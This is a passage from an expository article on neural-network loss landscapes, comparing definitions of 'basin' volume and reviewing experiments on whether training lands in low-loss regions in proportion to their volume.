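*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* then uses these volumes to argue that a random search is more likely to land in the "attraction basin" of a good minimum than in that of a bad one. The measurements support only the narrower claim that a point picked uniformly at random is more likely to fall in the larger star-shaped neighbourhood, because the volumes are calculated without following an optimizer from any starting point.

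A star-shaped volume can be finite even where the component's volume is infinite. In the two-weight network with loss ½(uv − 1)², at a threshold of 0.005, no straight low-loss line from (1, 1) is longer than about 1.2, although the low-loss strip around the branch is infinitely long. Multiplying u by α and dividing v by α keeps straight lines straight and preserves both area and loss, so every minimum on the branch has a star-shaped neighbourhood of the same area, even though some minima are much sharper than others.

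*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* gives a similar example and suggests that star-shaped volume may be more robust to rescaling than other measures of flatness. But the areas are equal only because the two layers have the same number of weights. In general, the rescaling multiplies the volume by α^(n₁ − n₂), where the layers have n₁ and n₂ weights. A ReLU network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs has 78,400 weights in its first layer and 1,000 in its second, without biases. Multiplying the first layer's weights by 1.01 and dividing the second's by 1.01 leaves every output unchanged, but multiplies the uniform volume of the neighbourhood by about 10³³⁴. An enormous volume ratio between two networks therefore doesn't always mean that they compute different functions.

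In its own experiments, *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* scales the random directions by the sizes of the network's filters, which reduces this sensitivity. The scaling also changes the unit of volume from one network to the next, so unless the estimate corrects for this, a ratio of two networks' volumes compares quantities measured in different units.

### Similar loss or similar behaviour

Scherlis and Belrose explicitly define the neighbourhood they measure as the largest star-shaped region around a chosen network in which a cost stays below a cutoff. They measure its size with either a uniform distribution or the Gaussian distribution of initial weights. The Gaussian gives a finite result even when some directions have no effect. For example, some pixels in their handwritten-digit data are never used, so the weights attached to them can take any value. Each such weight makes the volume infinite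 under the uniform measure but leaves the Gaussian probability unchanged.

The cost can be the loss or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much a network's predicted probabilities differ from those of the chosen network. Computing KL divergence requires a set of inputs but no correct answers. Its lowest possible value, zero, always occurs at the chosen network, so that network is a minimum of the cost even if training stopped before reaching a minimum of the loss. Scherlis and Belrose use KL divergence in their experiments, mostly with a cutoff of 0.01 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and inputs held out from training.

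For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability that random initial weights fall in the trained network's neighbourhood is about one in 10^360,000,000, or nearly 12 factors of ten per weight. The estimated probability is more likely to be too low than too high. As the cutoff was lowered, the estimated volume shrank roughly in proportion to the cutoff raised to the power n/2, where n is the number of weights. It would shrink this way if the cost function were quadratic in every direction.

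A KL neighbourhood can be much smaller than a loss neighbourhood. Two networks that fit the training data equally well may disagree on new images. If the straight line between them has low loss, each lies in the other's loss neighbourhood, but their KL neighbourhoods, measured on the new images, can be disjoint. Suppose both networks are completely confident in their predictions. Any network in both KL neighbourhoods has to give some probability to both answers on every image where they disagree. The best compromise is to give each answer probability ½, in which case the KL divergence from each network is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, on each of these images. At a cutoff of 0.01 nats, the neighbourhoods are therefore disjoint if the networks disagree on more than about 1.5% of the images.

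The drawback is that KL volume is less directly related to training. The optimizer lowers the loss on the training examples and does not use the inputs held out for the KL measurement. Scherlis and Belrose argue that KL neighbourhoods are a good proxy for loss neighbourhoods because KL divergence and the loss have closely related second derivatives. That argument applies only close to the chosen network, so it does not show how far each neighbourhood extends.

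Although they reserve "basin" for regions that flow towards low loss, they also write of "KL basins", meaning star-shaped neighbourhoods.

### How fast the volume grows

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different weights give the same function, asks how quickly a low-loss region grows as we raise the tolerance. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) draws a ball around a minimum and considers the volume V(ε) of the points inside it with loss less than ε above the minimum. For small ε,

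V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. If m = 1, multiplying the tolerance by a multiplies the volume by a^λ. The loss here is the population loss, which is averaged over all possible data rather than over the training set.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) explains that low-loss regions in ordinary statistical models look like ellipsoids, and that λ is half the number of weights. Flat directions lower λ, which leaves more volume at small tolerances. The logarithm appears when, for example, two lines of minima cross. This would happen in the two-weight network if its target were 0, because the minima would be the u-axis and the v-axis. The low-loss area in a square around the origin would then be proportional to δ(1 + ln(1/δ)), with δ = √(2ε), so λ = ½ and m = 2.

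The ball limits the region, but papers measure the volume inside it differently. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) uses the uniform measure and notes that one has to choose the radius. A larger radius can lower λ but never raise it, because λ for a region is the lowest value of λ at any point in it. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) weights the volume by a prior distribution over the network's weights, which can make it a probability. Neither measurement requires the points in the ball to be connected to the minimum by a low-loss path.

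The exponent λ describes how a volume grows but not its size. If the loss in the trough rises quadratically, λ is ½ for both networks, because each has one steep direction and one flat one. The tenfold difference in width appears only in the constant c.

Exponents can also rank minima in the opposite order from their volumes. Suppose the loss is y² near one minimum and (100y)⁴ near another. The exponents are ½ and ¼, so the second minimum has more volume at small enough tolerances, which here means below 10⁻⁸. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the half-widths are 0.01 and 0.001, so the first region is ten times as wide. A network that stops training at a loss well above 10⁻⁸ may never reach the range where the exponent decides the ranking. This is one reason Scherlis and Belrose measure the volume itself, at cutoffs they choose, instead of the exponent.

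### Noise levels in large language models

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025), Chen, Wei and colleagues use "basin" to mean a form of resistance to noise. They add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight and test the model on a benchmark. The model has a σ-basin on that benchmark if its average score with noise is nearly as high as its score without it. They report the basin's size as the noise level σ, not as a volume.

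Chen and colleagues tested models with about 7 to 8 billion weights on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. The scores stayed almost constant up to some noise level and then collapsed. These benchmarks count each answer as right or wrong, so a score can stay the same while the underlying probabilities change. When the team used benchmarks based on those probabilities, the curves were smooth and had no flat bottom. The flat region is therefore a region of nearly constant benchmark scores, and points within it can have quite different losses.

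In so many dimensions, noise vectors of a given strength all have nearly the same length, about σ√n. For σ = 0.01 and n = 7 billion weights, this is about 840. A test at one noise level therefore samples only a thin shell at that distance from the model. For Qwen2.5-7B on the safety benchmark, Chen and colleagues found with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions left the score unchanged at σ = 0.01. They also found directions in which a far shorter step destroyed all the abilities they tested. Both results can hold because such destructive directions make up a very small share of all directions.

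This gives a lower bound on volume. If the score stays constant out to a given radius along 90% of directions, the star-shaped region of constant score has at least 90% of the volume of a ball with that radius. There is no matching upper bound, because the region could extend much farther along a few directions, which could add far more volume than the whole ball contains. Small differences in σ also correspond to huge differences in volume. With 7 billion weights, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by about 10^2,100,000,000.

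Chen and colleagues mostly compare basins for different benchmarks in the same model. They found, for instance, that the coding basin of some models was smaller than the safety basin. Both basins surround the same weights, so their sizes indicate which ability noise destroys first, not which of two solutions training is more likely to find.

### When a ratio of volumes is a ratio of probabilities

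Overlap between regions doesn't matter if the aim is to describe a network briefly, as it was for Hochreiter and Schmidhuber. The description only has to specify one region around one network, and specifying a smaller region takes more bits, whether or not other networks' regions overlap with it.

Overlap matters when we ask how likely different kinds of solution are, because we can add the volumes of regions only if they are disjoint. If ten networks sit on the centre line in the wide half of the trough, each has a star-shaped neighbourhood of area 110. These areas add up to 1,100, ten times the area of the entire trough.

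*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* uses this kind of sum to explain why, on two of its tasks and with enough training data, training found solutions with smaller volumes than some it did not find. The paper suggests that many small minima with similar performance could together fill more space than a few large ones. That could be correct if the minima are separate. If they form a connected surface, there is no number of minima to multiply by, and we would need the volume of the combined region, counting each point once.

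The two halves of the trough don't overlap, so we can compare their low-loss areas, which are 100 for the wide half and 10 for the narrow half. If we pick points uniformly at random until one has low loss, that point will be in the wide half 91% of the time. If we instead train from starting points spread uniformly over the whole attraction region, 50% of the runs end in each half.

Scherlis and Belrose give a formula that connects the two results. For disjoint low-loss regions A and B,

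P(A)/P(B) = [μ(A)/μ(B)] × [D(A)/D(B)].

P is the probability that training ends in a region, μ is the region's volume under the distribution of initial weights, and D is the average density of trained networks in the region relative to that distribution. In the trough, the wide half has ten times the volume of the narrow half, but the narrow half has ten times as many trained networks per unit of area. The two ratios cancel, so training is equally likely to end in either half.

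The formula holds for any optimizer and any two disjoint regions with nonzero volume, so it can't by itself show that volume determines where training ends. A volume measurement leaves out the formula's second ratio. We could ignore that ratio if noisy training ran long enough to spread evenly over the trough, because the wide half would then hold ten times as many networks as the narrow half.

Attraction volumes already include both factors, but they give the right probabilities only when measured under the distribution that the starting weights come from. Suppose the starting values of x follow a Gaussian centred at 25 with a standard deviation of 25, independently of y. The wide half then receives about 4.3 times as many runs as the narrow half, even though their attraction areas are equal. The similarity to the ratio of 4.2 between the star-shaped neighbourhoods is a coincidence.

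Scherlis and Belrose propose measuring such a probability directly, by estimating the size of the region around an *initial* network from which training leads to a given final behaviour. If the estimate covered every initial network that leads to this behaviour, it would be the behaviour's attraction volume. But a star-shaped region around one initial network could miss most of that volume, as in the ring of oscillators.

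## Whether low-loss volume predicts where training ends

If training reached low-loss regions in proportion to their volume, we could predict its results without running an optimizer. We would draw weights at random from the initial distribution, keep the networks that fit the training data, and expect the same mix of solutions that training gives. This prediction fails for the invented trough in the previous section. Several groups have tested it on real networks, with conflicting results.

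### Comparing functions instead of minima

To compare the two volumes minimum by minimum, we would have to know where one minimum ends and the next begins. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, avoided this problem by grouping networks according to the function they compute. They define a function f as a list of labels for a fixed set of test inputs. With two classes and 100 test images, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible functions, or about 10³⁰. The test compares two probabilities for each of them:

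P_train(f) = the probability that training from random initial weights ends at a network that computes f

P_vol(f) = μ(weights that fit the training data and compute f) / μ(weights that fit the training data)

Here μ is the volume under the distribution of initial weights. P_train(f) is the total attraction volume of the weights that compute f, which Mingard and colleagues call the size of f's "basin of attraction". P_vol(f) is the share of the low-loss volume whose weights compute f, where "low loss" means classifying every training example correctly. This share is the Bayesian posterior probability of f when the prior is the distribution of initial weights.

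*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) had already made a smaller comparison of this kind, using a Boolean target function, and found that the two probabilities were close.

### A million training runs

In their main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 10,000 training images. To estimate P_train, they trained the network a million times, stopped each run at the first epoch without training errors, and counted how often each labelling of the 100 test images appeared.

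They could not estimate P_vol by counting, because random weights practically never classify 10,000 images correctly. Instead, they used a result about very wide networks. As the layers become infinitely wide, a random network's outputs on any set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution with a computable covariance. Conditioning this distribution on the training labels takes only matrix algebra. They made a million draws from the conditional distribution. Each draw gives outputs for the 100 test images, and the signs of these outputs are the predicted labels.

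The two samples had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the draws. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability in each sample. For functions like these, the two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for the training runs and 1.61% for the draws. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for other optimizers, for convolutional networks that classify pictures of clothing, and for a recurrent network that classifies film reviews.

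P_vol here is calculated for an infinitely wide network, not the one they trained. The calculation also treats the labels as numerical targets, so it conditions on outputs being close to those targets rather than on correct classification. Cross-entropy loss required a further approximation, and the match was less close.

The match is also less informative than the number of functions suggests. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so the probability of a function is roughly a product of error rates for single images. If trained and randomly sampled networks tend to misclassify the same few images, hundreds of function probabilities will agree.

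Attraction volume still depended on the optimizer's settings. With Adam and cross-entropy loss, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the average test error from 1.13% to 2.67%, although the low-loss volume does not depend on batch size. Mingard and colleagues call such differences second-order effects. That is reasonable for explaining why networks generalize at all, since P_vol varies by many orders of magnitude between good and bad functions, but less so for determining how often training reaches one good solution rather than another.

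They explain the correlation by arguing that when low-loss volumes differ this much, other influences on the attraction basins are unlikely to reverse the order. To see what happens when the differences are smaller, they replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones. The average test error was then 5.8% for the draws and 13.4% for the training runs. Functions that appeared in both samples made up 99.3% of the draws but only 24.3% of the training runs, so training still found nearly all the functions with a large volume, but most runs ended at other functions.

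### Guess and check

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, sampled the low-loss volume of finite networks directly. Using a procedure called guess and check, they drew all the weights uniformly between −1 and 1, tested the network on the training examples, and started again if it misclassified any. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, with more than 10,000 weights. The task was to distinguish two classes from MNIST or CIFAR-10, with between 2 and 32 training images.

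Among networks with similar loss, those found by guessing were about as accurate on new images as those trained with SGD, and Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis to explain this. Multiplying the weights of a ReLU network by a large number can lower its loss without changing any classification, so they normalized the weights of each layer before sorting the networks into bins by loss. In slides about the work, they acknowledge that SGD would do much better without the bins, because most of the guessed networks have higher normalized loss.

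The comparison without bins is the relevant one. If training ends at low normalized loss far more often than random draws do, its endpoints are not distributed in proportion to low-loss volume, even if networks with equal loss are equally accurate.

Guessing becomes too slow as the training set grows. A random function labels 32 two-class examples correctly once in about 4.3 billion tries. For larger sets, Chiang and colleagues used pattern search, which makes trial changes to the weights and keeps those that lower the loss. The results were again similar to SGD's, but according to the slides, these experiments do not directly support the volume hypothesis. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) uses pattern search to generate random networks with nearly zero loss "without implicit bias". Pattern search does not use gradients, but it starts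 at one point and moves downhill, so it has its own basins of attraction and does not sample low-loss regions in proportion to their volume.

### The scale of the initial weights

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the agreement to the way Chiang and colleagues initialized SGD. They produced 2,000 LeNets with each method, using 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. When the initial weights were uniform between −1 and 1, the average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With a standard initialization, which scales the weights to each layer's size, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess and check stayed about the same.

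Weights between −1 and 1 are large for this network, so its outputs are large. Once it classifies an example correctly by a wide margin, the loss on that example is almost flat. The two-class cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the margin, and at z = 20 its slope is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ in magnitude. Training therefore stalls soon after the network classifies every training image correctly, and many of the final networks have decision boundaries close to the training images.

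The scale of the weights doesn't affect guess and check, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network leaves its classifications unchanged. The share of the low-loss volume that computes each function is therefore the same for weights between −0.2 and 0.2 as for weights between −1 and 1. Only the attraction volumes change with the scale, so they can match the low-loss volumes closely at one scale but not at another.

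Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. These networks already classified all the training images correctly, but SGD improved their test accuracy in almost every case, and the results were no different from those of ordinary SGD runs. Training therefore does not stop at most random points in the zero-error region.

Different stopping rules could explain part of the conflict with Mingard and colleagues, who usually stopped at the first epoch without training errors, while Peleg and Hein trained for 60 epochs. But they are unlikely to explain all of it. Mingard and colleagues saw a similar correlation when they continued training with another optimizer, Adagrad, for 64 epochs at zero error. Peleg and Hein stopped some well-initialized runs after a single epoch, when their normalized losses were similar to those of guessed networks, and the SGD-trained networks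 were still more accurate at equal normalized loss. The studies differ much more in the amount of data, since Mingard and colleagues used 10,000 training images and Peleg and Hein used at most 32.

Widening the network made SGD more accurate but barely changed the accuracy of guess and check or the probability that a random network fits the data. Adding layers made guess and check less accurate, and made SGD either less accurate or no better. Peleg and Hein conclude that the benefit of width comes from the optimizer and the harm of depth comes from the architecture, at least for such small training sets.

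### Measuring volume with a random walk

*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a method from statistical physics to go beyond a few dozen examples. (This is a different Yang from the one who led the experiments on switching off training noise.) The method treats the weights as atomic positions and the training loss as energy. The entropy S(L, A) is then the logarithm of the volume of parameter space with training loss L and test accuracy A.

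They measured the entropy with Wang–Landau sampling, a random walk that becomes less likely to enter a combination of L and A the more often it has been there. The walk eventually spends equal time on rare and common combinations, and the accumulated penalties measure the volume of each. At each level of training loss, they compared networks typical of the volume with the average result of SGD.

| Task | Training examples | Weights | Typical network compared with SGD |
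|---|---|---|---|
| Points on two spirals | 40 | 116 | Much better |
| Handwritten digits | 250 | 362 | Better, mainly at low loss |
| House prices | 730 | 6,661 | Better |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 2,500 | 43,604 | Much better |
| Electronic property of polymers | about 450 | 38,501 | Slightly better or equal |

In the polymer task, both methods changed only the final layers of a pre-trained language model. In a separate test with 250 training examples, Yang and colleagues varied the network's width from 30 to 1,000 neurons per layer and trained it with Adam, because SGD did much worse. The advantage of typical networks shrank as width grew and was gone at width 1,000, where the network had more than a million weights.

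Yang and colleagues see these results as an explanation of why training finds solutions that generalize. The results support one part of the volume hypothesis, that most of the low-loss volume belongs to networks that generalize. But the hypothesis also claims that training finds solutions in proportion to their volume, which would make trained networks as accurate as typical low-loss ones. Trained networks were less accurate in most of these experiments and more accurate in those of Peleg and Hein, so both sets of results count against this second claim.

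*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* reports a larger gap in networks that grok, meaning they fit the training data long before they do well on new data. It compares gradient-based training to cooling a liquid so fast that it becomes a glass. The optimizer lowers the loss too quickly and traps the network in a minimum that does not generalize, although typical networks with the same training loss do much better on new data.

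### Counting binary networks

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) proposed that the conflicting results come from different amounts of data. They used networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, so a network with N weights has 2ᴺ possible settings, and volume becomes a count of settings. The base network had 75,958 weights, a version with an extra convolutional layer had 76,282, and a wider version had 151,862.

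They estimated g(A, Q), the number of settings that classify A training images and Q test images correctly. The procedure starts with g equal to 1 everywhere and repeats these steps:

1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, typically between three and nine, and compute the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
2. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)), which favours combinations that the walk has rarely visited.
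3. Multiply the estimate of g for the current combination by a factor f, which starts at about 2.718.
4. When the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, replace f with its square root and continue, until f is almost exactly 1.

Several walks ran in parallel on overlapping ranges of accuracy and sometimes exchanged networks. The longest computation took 645 hours. The counts fall steeply on both sides of their peak, so a randomly chosen network with no training errors almost certainly has a test accuracy near the peak. Pakman and colleagues compared the accuracy at the peak with the test accuracy of networks trained by gradient descent on the full training set or by SGD.

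For the base network on MNIST, the peak was at 28.5% with 30 training images, 66.6% with 300 and 75.0% with 600. Gradient descent reached 58.7%, 83.2% and 88.5%, so its lead fell from 30.2 percentage points to 16.6 and then 13.5. The table gives this lead over random sampling in all the experiments, including those on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

| Dataset and network | Gradient descent: 30, 300, 600 images | SGD: 30, 300, 600 images |
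|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2, 16.6, 13.5 | 27.4, 11.7, 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7, 8.3, 12.6 | 16.7, 6.5, 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6, 15.4, 11.9 | 27.1, 14.9, 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1, 14.4, 9.1 | 24.6, 7.3, 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2, 11.3, 5.4 | 17.5, 6.1, 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8, 15.5, 11.5 | 25.6, 14.9, 11.7 |

The lead fell sharply from 30 to 300 images in every case. From 300 to 600 images, it rose in four of the twelve comparisons: the deeper network on MNIST with both methods, and the base and deeper networks on Fashion-MNIST with SGD. These increases are small compared with the variation between training runs, so they are weak evidence against the trend.

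More training data makes randomly sampled solutions more accurate, even without an optimizer. A network with error rate e on new images classifies n further images correctly with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. Going from 30 to 300 images therefore shrinks the volume of networks with 40% errors by a factor of about 10⁶⁰ on average, and the volume of networks with 20% errors by a factor of about 10²⁶. The volume of the better networks relative to the worse ones increases by a factor of more than 10³³. Pakman and colleagues also found that the peak narrows as the training set grows, so the accuracy of a random solution becomes more predictable.

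Whether gradient descent's advantage over random solutions shrinks depends partly on how we measure it. The lead in percentage points has to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy. But the ratio of their error rates grew for the base network on MNIST, where random solutions made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images, 2.0 times as many with 300 and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

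Training set size also can't fully explain why the earlier results differ. Pakman and colleagues class the experiments of Yang and colleagues as having large training sets, but two of them used only 40 and 250 examples. Typical networks beat SGD in both, whereas gradient training led by 6 to 17 points in the binary networks with 300 examples. The experiments also differ in the number of weights per example, which was about 3 and 1.4 in those two and about 127 for the base binary network with 600 images. That would fit the finding that the advantage of typical networks disappears as networks get wider, but nobody has varied both quantities in one experiment. Pakman and colleagues caution that binary networks of moderate size differ from the networks people normally train.

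At 600 images, gradient training was still ahead by at least 5.4 points in every case. For the base network on MNIST, the counts cover only ten points around the peak and don't reach the accuracy of gradient descent. We therefore know that gradient descent's solutions are rare among networks with no training errors, but not how rare.

### Classes of solutions instead of single minima

Each network computes one function on the test inputs and has one test accuracy. Groups of networks defined by either property never overlap, whether or not low-loss paths connect their members, so their volumes can be added without double counting. Reordered copies of a network fall into the same group. None of these experiments required deciding how many minima there are.

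The drawback is that P_train and P_vol each measure all the solutions that compute the same function together. Suppose one region of volume 10 computes function A, and 100 separate regions of volume 1 each compute function B. Random sampling finds B ten times as often as A, although A's region is ten times as large as each of B's. So even perfect agreement between P_train and P_vol would not show that more training runs end in a larger minimum than in a smaller one.

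The two-weight network from earlier is an extreme case because all its minima compute the same function. If we leave out runs that diverge, P_train and P_vol for that function are both 1, so comparing them doesn't show that the sharp minima have low-loss volume but attract no runs at a large step size.

Measurements of single minima can still be useful. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* took networks trained on all of MNIST or CIFAR-10 and measured their star-shaped neighbourhoods using the loss on a small part of the data. These neighbourhoods were smaller than those of networks trained on the small part alone, even though the networks trained on all the data generalized much better. The difference in size could explain why training on little data doesn't find such good solutions. But it does not give the probability of finding them, which depends on how many there are and how training reaches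 them.

Grouping solutions by accuracy discards more information than grouping them by function. On 100 test images with two classes, 4,950 different functions make exactly two errors, so all of them have 98% accuracy. Comparing average accuracies discards still more. If every random solution were 80% accurate, while half the training runs reached 60% and half reached 100%, the averages would be equal but the two methods would share no solutions.

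A difference in average accuracy therefore proves that training does not follow the low-loss volume, but equal averages don't prove that it does. The gaps found by Peleg and Hein and by Pakman and colleagues are stronger evidence than the agreement found by Chiang and colleagues, or by Yang and colleagues at width 1,000. Mingard and colleagues' comparison of individual functions is the most demanding test that produced agreement, but it also relies the most on approximations.

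### Agreement between basins but not within them

Scherlis and Belrose distinguish several versions of the optimizer claim. The strong version is that training samples from the Bayesian posterior, so that the probability density of ending at weights θ is proportional to

ρ(θ) exp(−L(θ)),

where ρ is the density of a prior based on the initial weights and L is the loss, summed over the training examples. Two regions with the same loss would then receive runs in proportion to their volume under ρ. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks. It holds in principle for Langevin dynamics, which adds a suitable amount of random noise to each training step, but only after unrealistically long runs.

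According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), the probability that such sampling would end at a given minimum is the posterior integrated over the "bowl of attraction" around it. This combines the two definitions of a minimum, because attraction sets the boundary of the region and the loss determines the weight of each point inside it.

In ordinary training, the noise depends on the curvature, so runs do not reach the equilibrium density that uniform noise would produce along a valley. Scherlis and Belrose therefore propose a weaker version, the basin volume hypothesis, in which training may favour some parts of a basin over others, but the total probability of ending in each basin is proportional to its volume under the initial distribution.

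They state the hypothesis in terms of the volume of "neighborhoods", their term for low-loss regions, so it makes a prediction that could be false. If "basin" instead meant the attraction basin, measured under the distribution of starting weights, the hypothesis would be true by definition for noise-free training. The prediction about low-loss volume can fail even when the basins are completely separate. In the example of two wells on a line, the well with most of the low-loss volume at a threshold of 0.5 attracts fewer runs.

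The hypothesis does hold between the two branches of minima in the two-weight network, because by symmetry they have the same basin volume and the same low-loss volume. Within each branch, however, the two kinds of volume do not match.

Adding a second hidden unit joins the branches into one connected set. There is now only one basin, and every run that reaches a minimum ends in it. Because this basin also contains all the low-loss volume, the hypothesis is still true but no longer predicts anything. Training may still reach some solutions more often than others, but those solutions all lie within the same basin, where Scherlis and Belrose do not expect volume to predict where training ends.

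Nguyen's theorems show that sufficiently wide networks also have a single connected low-loss region at every threshold, so we would have to divide that region into parts to get a prediction. Dividing it by function gives the comparison that Mingard and colleagues made, but the weaker hypothesis doesn't imply that the two quantities they compared should be equal. We could instead divide it at narrow passages that training rarely crosses. This fits the idea behind the hypothesis better, but which passages are rarely crossed would depend on the training noise and the length of the run, so the low-loss volume of each part would depend on the optimizer as well as on the loss.
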